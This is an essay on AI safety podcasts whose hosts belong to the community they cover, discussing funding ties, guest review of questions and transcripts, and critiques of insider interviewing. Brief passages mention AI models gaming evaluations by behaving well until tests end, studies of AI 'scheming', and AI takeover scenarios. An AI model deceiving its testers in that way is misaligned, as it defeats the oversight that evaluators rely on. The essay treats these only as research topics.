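# AI safety podcasts hosted by insiders, and what their interviews can and cannot show

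## The shows, their hosts and who pays for them

AI safety podcasts are long interviews in which people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence explain their work and what they expect to happen. Much of what outsiders can learn about how these researchers think comes from four such shows: the 80,000 Hours Podcast, AXRP, the Future of Life Institute Podcast and The Inside View. On all four, the host belongs to the same community as most of the guests.

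Those circles make up the AI safety community, a network of researchers, organisations, funders and online forums concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Its members' most serious worry is existential risk, which means human extinction or, as AXRP's host Daniel Filan writes on the show's website, "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential".

Many of the community's organisations grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles donors and advocacy groups, traces the movement to two organisations, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, in the late 2000s and early 2010s. The overlap between EA and AI safety is large but incomplete, since effective altruists also fund global health and some AI safety researchers didn't come through the movement. Adam Gleave, a safety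 researcher who was then helping to run a grant fund, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report that EA had influenced a large fraction of the people in the field. Gleave was grateful for the movement's support but considered it a failure that the field was missing a much larger pool of AI researchers with no EA connections.

An insider interviewer, such as a doctoral student interviewing colleagues from the same research centre, belongs to the guest's community and shares its vocabulary, aims or employers. A newspaper reporter questioning an AI company about its safety plans is an outsider. People disagree about whether an insider's closeness gives the public a fuller and truer account of the guest's views or just a more comfortable one, and about how reliable the published episode is as a record. Knowing who the hosts are, whom they work for and where the money comes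 from helps in judging these questions.

### The 80,000 Hours Podcast

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. Its podcast began in June 2017, with Rob Wiblin as the main host and Keiran Harris as producer, according to the *80,000 Hours Podcast* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. 80,000 Hours promises "unusually in-depth conversations about the world's most pressing problems" and about how listeners can use their careers to solve them. Earlier guests covered subjects as varied as the chicken industry and the philosophy of consciousness, but the team now expects about four in five episodes to be about AI.

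Episodes usually feature one guest for several hours. A March 2020 episode with Ben Todd on the organisation's key ideas ran to 2 hours 57 minutes. Wiblin has often asked for questions on the EA Forum before an interview, as he did in 2022 for Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Members of the community could therefore suggest questions as well as answer them. Listeners can also join an advisory group, which receives a survey after every episode. Qureshi explains in *Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast* that the team uses the replies to decide whom to interview and how to structure episodes.

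Wiblin studied genetics and economics, worked as a research economist for Australian government agencies, and then joined the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, where he became executive director. He moved to 80,000 Hours in 2015 as head of research. Luisa Rodriguez, the second host, did cost-effectiveness analysis for the charity evaluator GiveWell, among others, and research at Rethink Priorities and the Future of Humanity Institute. She then became chief of staff to Will MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and helped research his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill has been a guest on the show more than once.

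Zershaaneh Qureshi, the newest host, earned a degree in mathematics and philosophy, then worked in the water industry for three years, much of that time on desalination. She switched to AI risk in late 2023 and spent a year researching when transformative AI might arrive. She then joined 80,000 Hours as a researcher and writer before moving to the podcast.

Her arrival was part of an expansion. In *Changes to the 80k podcast*, Hutchinson (2025) wrote that she had taken over the show's strategy so that Wiblin could concentrate on hosting. Until then he had also managed the team and led the search for a new board when 80,000 Hours separated from its parent charity, Effective Ventures. In 2026, My Podcast Data's *80,000 Hours Podcast* listing showed 338 episodes and a new one about every ten days.

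The largest donor to 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that used the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and whose main funders are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. 80,000 Hours reports in *Our donors* that it had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has donated every year since 2017 except 2021, and no other donor on the list has given more than £2 million.

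The smaller donors to 80,000 Hours include its own staff, who gave up part of their salaries. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, gave between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017. His trading firm, Alameda Research, gave between £50,000 and £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. The donations went to 80,000 Hours as a whole, which also runs a job board and a careers advice service, and the donor list has no separate figure for the podcast.

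### AXRP

AXRP (pronounced "axe-urp"), the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is a much smaller undertaking. Filan launched it in December 2020 as a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The first three guests, Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, were all CHAI researchers, as CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021) noted.

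Filan usually discusses a piece of work with the researcher who did it, or occasionally with two, to find out why they wrote it and how it might lower the chance of an existential catastrophe. The show's "About" page describes conversations about papers. On the home page, Filan uses the broader word "research", which fits later episodes on suing AI companies, AI-enabled coups and property rights for AI systems.

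Every AXRP episode has a transcript. The list has reached episode 49, in which Caspar Oesterheld discusses program equilibrium, a topic in game theory. It also includes a run of short interviews, numbered 38.0 to 38.8. Filan (2025) introduced one of them as part of a series from the Bay Area Alignment Workshop, which the safety organisation FAR.AI runs. Gleave, the guest on AXRP's first episode, founded FAR.AI.

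Filan's career has stayed within the field. He was a PhD candidate at CHAI when the show began and received his doctorate in 2024. METR's *Daniel Filan* page lists a post as senior research manager at MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, and then his current job on METR's technical staff, but gives no starting date for either. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, and Filan works there on risk assessment. The podcast has featured both organisations. A notice about MATS applications appeared in its feed between episodes 35 and 36, and episode 47 is an interview with David Rein about METR's research on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

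Filan has raised small amounts of money for AXRP. In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant fund, gave him $5,280 for audio editing, transcription and recording space. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and assessed the application, had listened to or read several episodes and thought Filan asked good questions. Two of the fund's managers, Gleave and Oliver Habryka, took no part in the vote or the final discussion. The grant report doesn't explain why, but Gleave had been a guest on AXRP and had worked with Filan at CHAI, which would be enough reason for him to stay out. Listeners can also support the show through the subscription site Patreon or the donation site Ko-fi.

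### The Future of Life Institute Podcast

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which started in 2014, does advocacy as well as funding research. It organised the 2023 open letter that called on AI companies to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and it lobbies on the European Union's AI Act. On its podcast site, FLI describes the show as part of a mission that also includes grantmaking, education and policy advocacy.

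The podcast's launch date is uncertain. CastFox's *Future of Life Institute Podcast* page, a partly machine-generated directory entry, lists it as active for ten years, which would put its launch around 2016. Lucas Perry hosted it in earlier years. Gus Docker, who studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen, is now its host and director. The Future of Life Institute's *Gus Docker* biography also describes him as active in Effective Altruism Denmark.

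Guests include researchers, policy specialists and philosophers, and the show also covers biotechnology and nuclear weapons. FLI has also produced limited series, including a 29-episode AI Alignment Podcast on how to make AI systems do what people intend. An April 2025 interview with Allison Duettmann about cooperation with future AI systems lasted an hour and 36 minutes. The show is still running, and Castbox's *Future of Life Institute Podcast* listing had reached 267 episodes in 2026.

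The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. He made a very large gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. According to FLI's *Finances* page, he has no role in the institute's decisions.

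Elon Musk paid for FLI's first programme of AI safety grants soon after the institute began. FLI now refuses money from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it lists Musk's company as one of these. It also takes no government money. Docker's employer is therefore more financially independent of the AI industry than its critics might assume, but he still works for an organisation with a political position on the subject of most interviews.

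### The Inside View

Michaël Trazzi's show, The Inside View, takes its name from a forecasting term. An inside view is a prediction based on the details of the case at hand rather than on how similar cases turned out (the outside view). Trazzi set up the podcast for people to discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI. It was running by 2022, and he did everything himself, from preparing the questions to editing the video.

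The six most recent episodes of Trazzi's *The Inside View* on Apple Podcasts date from January to August 2024 and last between 33 minutes and two and a quarter hours. They vary more than AXRP's. Owain Evans and Evan Hubinger discuss their own papers, and Holly Elmore argues for pausing AI development. Another guest, Emil Wallner, is a friend of Trazzi's who builds AI products and favours faster progress. One episode is partly a cross-post, which one show makes and another republishes. In it, Nathan Labenz of the Cognitive Revolution podcast interviews Gleave, and then Trazzi interviews Labenz. The latest entry on the page for *The Inside View* is the Evans interview, dated 23 August 2024.

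In *Making 52 AI Alignment Video Explainers and Podcasts*, Trazzi asked for up to $40,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund such projects, to cover a year of weekly videos and interviews. Patreon brought in only about $100 a month from 16 supporters. Trazzi warned in the proposal that he might underestimate how long each video would take and have to make fewer of them. He has since closed the project.

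Trazzi later directed a documentary about SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate advanced AI, and in the summer of 2025 he was posting short clips about AI risk on TikTok and YouTube every day. That September he began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, a few days after another activist, Guido Reichstadter, started one outside Anthropic in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard (2025) described Trazzi as an activist and former AI researcher. He afterwards released a 22-minute film about the strike. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he presented the film as his answer to a sceptic who had doubted that the strike would do any good.

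In January 2024 Trazzi interviewed Elmore, who then led the American side of the Pause AI movement, and asked what protests could achieve. By 2026 he was organising marches under the name Stop the AI Race. The first, on 21 March, drew nearly 200 people to Anthropic's offices, as Futurism reported. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) announced a second for July, at which marchers would ask AI companies to commit to halting development of more powerful models if every other major developer did the same. In September he called a third, to demand that San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city.

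### What ties the hosts to their guests

A host can be an "insider" in several ways, and one doesn't require the others. The loosest is sharing the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. Trazzi holds that belief, and for most of the podcast's life he didn't work for a safety organisation. Sharing the belief also doesn't require loyalty to the people interviewed, and Trazzi went on to protest outside companies that employ some of his guests. He still had personal ties there, and in his report to donors on the hunger-strike film he mentioned comments he had received from "my DeepMind friends".

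Filan is closer to his guests' daily work. He is trained to follow a technical argument and has a professional interest in whether it is sound. He may also meet the guest again as a colleague, a job applicant or a reviewer. Wiblin and his co-hosts know the same people, but more through careers advice, philosophy and research on priorities than through technical work.

Employment is a closer tie, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, has given interviews both with and without it. He and Filan had no employer in common when Filan interviewed him for AXRP, although Filan introduced FLI as one of the oldest and most prominent organisations in the field. In 2026, Aguirre discussed his essay series *A Better Path for AI* on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, which is published by the institute he leads.

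Money also connects the shows, though less visibly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given 80,000 Hours between £100,000 and £400,000 over the years. He has also donated to FLI and has sat on its board since it began. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* that he gave $675,000 that year to the fund that had supported AXRP. The fund had already paid Filan's grant by then. Rodriguez was a guest manager at the fund that June and July.

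Open Philanthropy, the main backer of 80,000 Hours, had given FLI $1.9 million by 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry. Open Philanthropy also employed Bergal when she recommended the AXRP grant. FLI gave $20,000 of the $143,000 that Trazzi raised for his SB 1047 documentary, as he reports in Manifund's *Grow An AI Safety Tiktok Channel To Reach Ten Million People*. That money was for the film, not The Inside View.

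Some of these sums matter far more to their recipients than others. A $5,280 grant for editing and transcription gives a funder little influence over a host who earns a living elsewhere, whereas 80,000 Hours would be a very different organisation without Coefficient Giving's money. 80,000 Hours discloses this relationship on its job board, where the *Coefficient Giving* page has a disclaimer naming the grantmaker as its largest funder. The page also links to podcast interviews with Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who have both worked for the grantmaker.

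## The case for: a friendly interviewer who knows the subject

Rob Wiblin and Keiran Harris think their closeness to guests makes for better interviews, and they don't treat it as a flaw that disclosure has to fix. Their fullest defence of this view is a 113-minute conversation, *Rob and Keiran on the philosophy of The 80,000 Hours Podcast*. 80,000 Hours (2022) released it on 28 February as the first of three episodes launching a second podcast, 80k After Hours. They probably recorded it in 2021, because Wiblin says in it that the main show started four years earlier.

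The interviewers were Aaron Bergman and Kearney Capuano, who were starting a podcast for the effective altruism group at Georgetown University. Bergman had heard most of the show's episodes and wondered aloud whether he agreed with 80,000 Hours too much. So the best account of friendly interviewing comes from a friendly interview, in which Wiblin and Harris explain their methods to people who admire them. It's a good guide to what the hosts believe about their show, but weaker evidence that the methods work, since neither interviewer asked them to prove it.

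### Wiblin's defence of the softball interview

Wiblin and Harris run their interviews as collaborations. In the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, Wiblin observes that people tend to think of a serious interview as slightly adversarial, with the interviewer exposing a weak argument or some fault in the guest. On their show, guests can see all the questions before recording and strike any they don't like. Afterwards, they can read a transcript and remove anything they said. Harris adds that guests can also re-record sections and that the show never uses anything against their wishes. He says the aim is to "present the best version of guests' views".

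Wiblin grants that this makes it "a very softball interview", meaning that guests can state their views without having to defend them, but he denies that this is a problem.

His argument starts with the choice of guest. 80,000 Hours looks for people with an unusual and instructive view of the world, and Wiblin thinks the hard part is getting them to explain it fully enough for a listener to see the problem as they do. As Bergman put it, a conventional interviewer takes somebody famous and grills them to sort their good ideas from the bad, whereas 80,000 Hours does its sorting before the interview. Some filter is necessary because no host can talk to everybody about everything.

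Guests can cut passages after recording, which is meant to make them less cautious. Wiblin thinks people have become cagey because a badly phrased remark can set off a backlash on social media. A guest who can't take anything back has to work out how to express an idea and, at the same time, how somebody might use the wording against them. Wiblin has felt this himself as a guest on shows that didn't let him review the recording. Harris thinks guests in that position will always be too careful, because a slip could be a disaster while extra frankness might make the interview 15% better. Review also relaxes the host, who can try a joke knowing Harris will cut it if it isn't funny.

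Guests also need time to become candid. Authors promoting a book often have about an hour of practised material, and Harris says a three-hour interview forces them to go beyond it. Wiblin finds the best content often comes in the third or fourth hour, after he and the guest have replied to each other several times.

Wiblin also doubts that tough questioning gets as much out of people as journalists suppose, because trained speakers can divert almost any question. He applies this even to Joe Biden, then the US president, who he says would turn down an interview that looked too difficult or give evasive answers. Wiblin thinks Biden might at least explain his priorities if his staff could remove any gaffes. He would rather let a guest decline one subject and hear about another.

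That comparison slightly favors the friendly interview, because it compares a successful friendly interview with a failed hostile one. Even a failed hostile interview can be informative. Viewers who watch a politician dodge the same question three times learn that he won't answer it. If he had the question removed beforehand, they don't learn that anyone wanted to ask it. Wiblin's point is stronger for people who would otherwise refuse to appear, since the alternative to a softball interview with them is no interview.

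### Does guest review produce candour in the published text?

Guests plausibly speak more freely when they can cut remarks afterward, but the public benefits only from what they leave in. Suppose a guest has ten risky remarks to make. On a show without review, she keeps all ten to herself. On 80,000 Hours, she makes all ten, reads the transcript a week later and cuts six. Listeners gain four remarks, but only the ones she judged harmless to herself, and they don't know that the other six existed.

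Wiblin relies on something like this. He says guests can speak first and realize later that a remark is fine to publish. The interview with Bergman contains two small examples. Bergman believed Wiblin and Harris had removed a question about the nature of consciousness from his list. Near the end he asked it anyway, adding that they might cut the exchange. Wiblin protested that he was extremely unqualified to answer, then explained why he isn't persuaded that consciousness is an illusion. Harris gave his view too, and the whole discussion stayed in. Bergman also suggested cutting his story about praising a writer on Twitter and tagging the wrong man, but that stayed in as well.

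In both cases somebody hesitated, spoke and later let the words stand, just as Wiblin would predict. Nobody could have lost a job over either remark, though. Wiblin himself expects review to fail for guests who do face that risk. He says of senior people with many stakeholders to please that "anything interesting probably would have to be cut out". Wiblin and Harris gave no figures for how often guests cut passages or what they tend to remove, so it's hard to say how many guests fall between these extremes.

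Seeing the questions beforehand gives guests time to look up a figure or recall an example, but it also tempts them to prepare a speech. Wiblin complains in the 80,000 Hours interview that guests often arrive with notes and want to keep them open on a laptop. He says their tone changes as soon as they start reading, and he loses interest. He and Harris therefore persuade guests to answer without text in front of them, which restores some of the spontaneity lost when they see the questions early.

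Guests who help write the questions don't always make them easy. Before an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, the physicist Michael Nielsen drafted thirteen questions that Cowen might ask him and published them as *Questions for Podcasts*. In one, Nielsen suggests that he is following the herd by writing about existential risk from AI and asks whether he can't find a better way to contribute. But he notes that the most interesting questions are often ones people don't know to ask themselves. A guest can't suggest those questions, and may well remove them if the host suggests them.

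The rules at 80,000 Hours may have changed since 2021. The show has since added more staff and a new head of strategy, and the newest entries under Harris's name in 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* date from November 2024. Practice at the other shows is less clear. On AXRP's home page, Filan describes what he hopes to learn from researchers but gives no rule about previewing questions or cutting answers. The Future of Life Institute Podcast and The Inside View don't seem to have public rules either. Trazzi once told viewers of The Inside View that his camera's battery had run out and that AI had generated some of the footage, with the guest's consent, but this doesn't show whether guests could change what they had said.

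### Who decides that a guest is worth hearing?

An interview with easy questions depends on how well the hosts choose their guests. If they choose well, there may be little need to test the guest in front of an audience, but nothing later in the process is likely to catch a bad choice.

Harris calls guest selection by far the most important part of making a podcast. He recommends asking other people's opinions of a potential guest and holding a 20-minute test call, then being ruthless about anyone who communicates badly or has little to say. These are sensible tests of whether someone will make a good episode, but a fluent guest with an original theory could pass them all and still be wrong. Wiblin interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried months before Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

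Wiblin points out that the show chooses the topic on which each guest is strongest, and often invites guests when their work is going particularly well. He mentions this to reassure listeners who feel inferior to the guests, but it is also a reason not to assume that a guest's judgement is as good on other subjects.

The host's opinions also affect which guests appear, as Wiblin openly acknowledges. As an economist, he is fairly positive about markets. He wishes he had found more guests who could argue persuasively that markets are the wrong tool in some area, or who could make a more socialist case. He doesn't find those arguments very persuasive, so he has trouble finding guests who he thinks will persuade him. One exception was Mushtaq Khan, an economist who favours more intervention than Wiblin does, but whom Wiblin found compelling.

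Wiblin defends gentle questions by saying that he has already selected people worth hearing. This argument has a serious weakness, because he is less likely to select people whose conclusions he rejects. A guest who shares his views is therefore more likely to be invited and is then questioned gently. Harris says that the pair plan their topics every quarter and try to fill any gaps they notice. They had added episodes on global health that year for this reason, although neither would choose to work on it directly.

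Trazzi's standard is looser. Introducing a guest who was much more optimistic about AI than most alignment researchers, he told The Inside View's audience that he disagreed with many of the guest's assumptions. He had invited the man because he was articulate and because people in AI needed to understand how software engineers and researchers in symbolic reasoning saw the technology. A host with that standard can invite guests he finds unconvincing, but he can't claim, as Wiblin does, that his choice of guests takes the place of criticizing them.

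AXRP has a partial safeguard that the others lack. Filan began by interviewing three colleagues, which is about as narrow a choice of guests as a host could make. But he planned each interview around a paper, as he explained in *Announcing AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2020), so a doubtful listener can read the paper and check whether the conversation skipped a problem. That's much harder when a guest's worldview is recorded mainly in a four-hour interview.

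### The advantages of an expert host

Wiblin's argument so far applies to any patient, kind interviewer. The case for insiders also depends on their knowledge of the subject. A host who has read the guest's paper can skip the basics and ask about the step that looks weak.

Nielsen makes the general case in *Questions for Podcasts*. He finds most podcasts boring because the interviewers pretend to be ignorant listeners and ask questions whose answers they already know. He thinks a well-prepared interviewer should treat the guest's published work as common knowledge, explain some of it to the audience where necessary, and ask "frontier questions" that clarify it or go beyond it.

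80,000 Hours works much this way. Harris says he and Wiblin sometimes prepare five to ten pages of questions they never use. They also like to open an episode with a talk the guest has already given, which covers the basics and leaves the whole interview for new material. Preparation is one reason the episodes are so long. Reading a guest's book, arranging a microphone and agreeing on a date take about as much effort for a 20-minute conversation as for a four-hour one, so Wiblin would rather interview fewer people at greater length.

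He contrasts this with science reporting in a newspaper that needs a large readership. Few readers know much biology, so the reporter asks how the scientist felt about the discovery. 80,000 Hours is funded by donations and can continue even if it loses some of its audience. It can spend the last half hour of an episode on what to do about the problem, even if only six listeners could act on it. A former guest wrote on the economics blog EconLog that Wiblin's interviews were among the most in-depth and well-prepared anywhere. Guests are good judges of whether an interviewer has done the reading, but they may be less reliable on whether he should have been tougher.

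Filan relies on expertise even more than Wiblin does. The show's home page and "About" page don't describe how he prepares, so the episodes are better evidence of what his training adds. In December 2021 he interviewed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse "in expectation", or on average across the possible outcomes. Filan asked whether he meant the loss if alignment definitely failed, or a figure that already allowed for the chance that alignment would succeed.

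The two readings give very different estimates. An expected loss is the chance of failure multiplied by the damage that failure would do. If Christiano had meant the damage alone, humanity would have kept 80% or 90% of its potential even after failing. With a one-in-five chance of failure, the expected loss would have been only 2% to 4%. Christiano answered that his figure already included the uncertainty about whether people would fail. If they definitely got alignment wrong in the worst way, he expected a loss close to 100%.

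Christiano's original claim could be taken as either of two very different opinions. A listener could easily have come away with the wrong one, and a less numerate host might not have noticed. Filan's question cleared this up without being hostile or making Christiano take anything back. This is the best kind of evidence for the expertise argument, because anybody can see how the answer changes the meaning of the claim.

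It's less clear that the host has to belong to the guest's community. A statistician with no interest in AI safety could have asked Christiano the same question. Wiblin says he isn't really an expert on almost anything the show covers and calls his own contributions amateur opinions. His knowledge comes largely from preparation, and outsiders can prepare too. Walker hosts a general-interest podcast and has to learn each guest's subject. In *Behind the Scenes with Andy Matuschak*, Matuschak, a software designer, questions him about his research methods as he prepares to interview the economist Larry Summers.

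In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Asya Bergal gave a related argument for funding AXRP. Bergal found that researchers' talks could be easier to understand than their papers, citing Jared Kaplan's talk on his scaling laws work, which describes how AI models improve as they get larger. Informal conversation can also reveal why researchers did the work and how confident they are in its conclusions, which papers often leave out. This is a good reason to publish interviews with researchers, but not specifically to have a colleague conduct them, since Kaplan's talk had the same benefit without an interviewer.

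Being an insider probably helps a host most with things that nobody has written down, such as which results other researchers privately doubt. But Harris warns that a host who has read five of the guest's papers will ask questions that listeners can't follow, so he advises new podcasters to write down the questions they had when they first opened the work. The problem is worse when the host and guest are friends, because they slip into terms that nobody outside their small group knows. Bergman admitted that people in his circles say "failure mode" all the time.

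Wiblin has mostly had good experiences interviewing friends. Episodes with people he knows well have often been audience favourites, perhaps because those guests trust him and relax. The failures came when he hadn't prepared much and had no definite topic, and the conversation became aimless and a little cliquish. His remedy is to prepare for friends as he would for strangers and to interview them on subjects they know thoroughly. This keeps listeners from getting confused, but it's still awkward for him to challenge someone he'll meet again.

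The insider shows reach some newcomers. Cameron Holmes, who called himself an outsider, commented on Trazzi's funding page that the videos and interviews had introduced him to AI alignment and its key concepts. He was already paying to support the show, though, and people who stopped listening early had little reason to comment. AXRP had a more specialised audience and, according to Bergal, 200 to 400 downloads per episode in March 2021. Filan could assume much more background knowledge than a newspaper could.

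### Guests who hold power

Wiblin doesn't recommend his method for everyone. He accepts that it would seem ridiculous to let a politician vet the questions and cut the answers, and that interviewers have good reason to be adversarial with very powerful people. He doesn't fully resolve the tension between this view and his remark about Biden. In practice he avoids interviewing politicians because he doubts that more than a few elected representatives would be candid with him.

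Wiblin is also wary of interviewing people who run part of a large organisation and have to keep many others happy. They wouldn't feel safe in a candid three-hour interview, even if they could cut parts of it, because saying anything new and edgy could get them fired. The show's team keeps a list of their names and waits for them to resign or retire. He thinks people can be much more interesting at 66, when they no longer need anyone to hire them, than they were while leading part of the World Health Organization.

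This limit matters more for AI than for most of the show's older subjects, because many of the best-informed people work for the companies building the technology. Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind discussed his employer's approach to safety on AXRP. By Wiblin's reasoning, someone in that position can explain the approach in detail but has less freedom to say where it falls short. Former insiders can be franker. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, appears in 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* discussing whether the United States is really racing China to build advanced AI. But if a company is about to release a dangerous model, the public needs frank information before the company's managers have left.

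Some people do speak bluntly while still running an organisation. In the same collection, Beth Barnes, the head of METR, argues that each decision AI companies make is reasonable on its own, but that their behaviour is reckless when one looks at the world as a whole.

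## The case against: shared assumptions and a recruiting purpose

Barnes was criticising AI companies, which many people in AI safety already distrust. Critics of insider interviewing care more about questions that could embarrass the AI safety community, such as whether its forecasts are sound and whether it spends its money well. They think insider hosts are badly placed to ask them, because hosts tend to share their guests' beliefs and often depend on the same people. Some hosts also want their listeners to join the cause.

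### What Ahmed and colleagues studied

The main academic study behind this criticism is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Shazeda Ahmed wrote it with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, her colleagues at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf.

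Ahmed and colleagues argue that people drawn to effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that shaping the far future is a moral priority) have merged into one "epistemic community". By this they mean a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They wanted to find out how it sustains itself. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says the team started with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body.

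They analysed four of the community's activities: online community-building (web forums and careers advice), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. To illustrate, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, finds the forums and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading the safety papers that other members post.

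The four activities don't include podcasts. The research treats 80,000 Hours as a careers adviser, and Ahmed recalls on Overthink that the team looked at its website at the very beginning. Ahmed says its job board sends people to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed thinks AI safety now has too much money to count as neglected. These observations don't measure how anyone conducts an interview.

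The study is still relevant to the shows. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on it to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks an "epistemic monoculture" in which everyone has the same ideas. A long, friendly interview can add to a guest's reputation. But the critics have mostly not explained why a close community would produce poor interviews.

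They also have their own close community. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Burrell, Metcalf, Ahmed and the philosopher Émile Torres about the special issue. Burrell said that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf called the process "supportive" and said that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative or too sweeping. Ahmed's findings may still be right, but sympathetic reviewers are less likely to catch an exaggeration.

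### Questions that neither person thinks to ask

Suppose a host and a guest both expect human-level AI by 2030, and the host asks how a donor should spend $10 million on safety research. The guest would spend it all on testing models for dangerous behaviour, because interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might take fifteen years to produce useful results. The host objects that a clever model could recognise the tests and behave well until they were over. They argue for twenty minutes, and the guest moves a third of the money to interpretability.

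This host has pushed back and the guest has revised a claim, but neither has asked why they expect human-level AI by 2030. If it's more likely to arrive in 2055, interpretability research that takes fifteen years would still be finished in time, and the guest would no longer have their main reason for neglecting it.

A listener could easily conclude that the host had tested the guest's whole position. A tougher interviewer with the same beliefs would have missed the same question, so eliminating easy questions would not fix the problem.

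On Overthink, Ahmed says the field's leading figures "never have to talk about" what everyone stands to lose if they're wrong, which could include money, time and people's careers. Ahmed urges anyone with access to these figures to ask them about it in a public interview.

An insider interview can reveal which belief a guest's argument depends on. In the three-hour interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says that much of the case for planning so far ahead relies on the theory that AI could advance faster than anyone expects. If people could simply adapt as problems came up, he says, he would be tempted to work on something else. He also allows that AI able to do nearly everything human scientists do might be 30 years away.

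It's less clear that the host drew this out of him. In the highlight 80,000 Hours printed from this part of the interview, Wiblin accepts the premise for the moment and says that very strange things might then happen as early as 2027. That is a natural follow-up from someone who already finds fast progress plausible. But the full discussion of the subject lasted 17 minutes, so one exchange is a poor guide to how well he tested the premise.

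Shared beliefs can also affect how people interpret new evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", which means an AI system secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. They compare these studies to research from about 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. They warn that people who fear rogue AI may over-interpret its behaviour in the same way, especially because a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers. An interviewer from the same circle is likely to find the same interpretation natural.

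People who might question the assumptions that hosts and guests share often work outside AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines the split between AI safety and AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as biased hiring software. In a network of more than 6,000 papers, researchers connected mainly with others in their own field, and the links between the two fields were fragile.

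One reply is that specialist journalists in every field share assumptions with the people they interview. A medical journalist who asks a cardiologist to compare two blood-pressure drugs doesn't first ask for proof that high blood pressure is harmful. If every episode reopened the question of when advanced AI will arrive, there would be little time for anything else.

AI's critics do the same in their own interviews. Hendrix asked his four guests whether people face a false choice between criticising AI and recognising its benefits, and added that he certainly believed they did. Burrell agreed. All four had edited or written for the special issue, so nobody was there to defend the other side.

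That reply works best when the premise is already settled. The journalist can cite clinical trials showing that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. Nobody can run a trial on when human-level AI will arrive, so a host who skips that question is relying on a forecast.

Agreement can still come from evidence. Karnofsky began as a sceptic about AI risk and made it the focus of his work only after about 14 years of learning about it. His agreement with Wiblin counts in favour of their conclusions if they examined the arguments separately, but counts for much less if Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because the people around him did. Listeners can't tell which happened without hearing the reasons, which a host can draw out in a few minutes by asking what would change the guest's mind.

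A guest who gives a date in a published interview also risks being proved wrong, because critics can check the prediction. In 2024 Ahmed wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say when the time was up. Those deadlines fall between 2027 and 2029.

### What a hard question costs the host

Even a host who thinks of an awkward question may have reasons not to ask it. Listeners would share the benefit, but the host alone would risk annoying a friend, a future employer or the person who approves next year's grant. Even without any threat, the host may soften the question or drop it.

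Transformer, a publication that covers AI, gives the most detailed account of these ties. Its reporter, Celia Ford, describes researchers and funders who work in the same few buildings, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. She writes that most Bay Area safety researchers have close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. She fears that people in such a small community may mistake groupthink for truth and let a few ideas dominate their priorities.

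METR shows how the ties overlap. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano now leads safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

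Money can also influence which research seems promising. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, publicly called the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. A host who works in that branch, or who hopes for a grant to make episodes about it, has little to gain from raising Hendrycks's objection with a guest.

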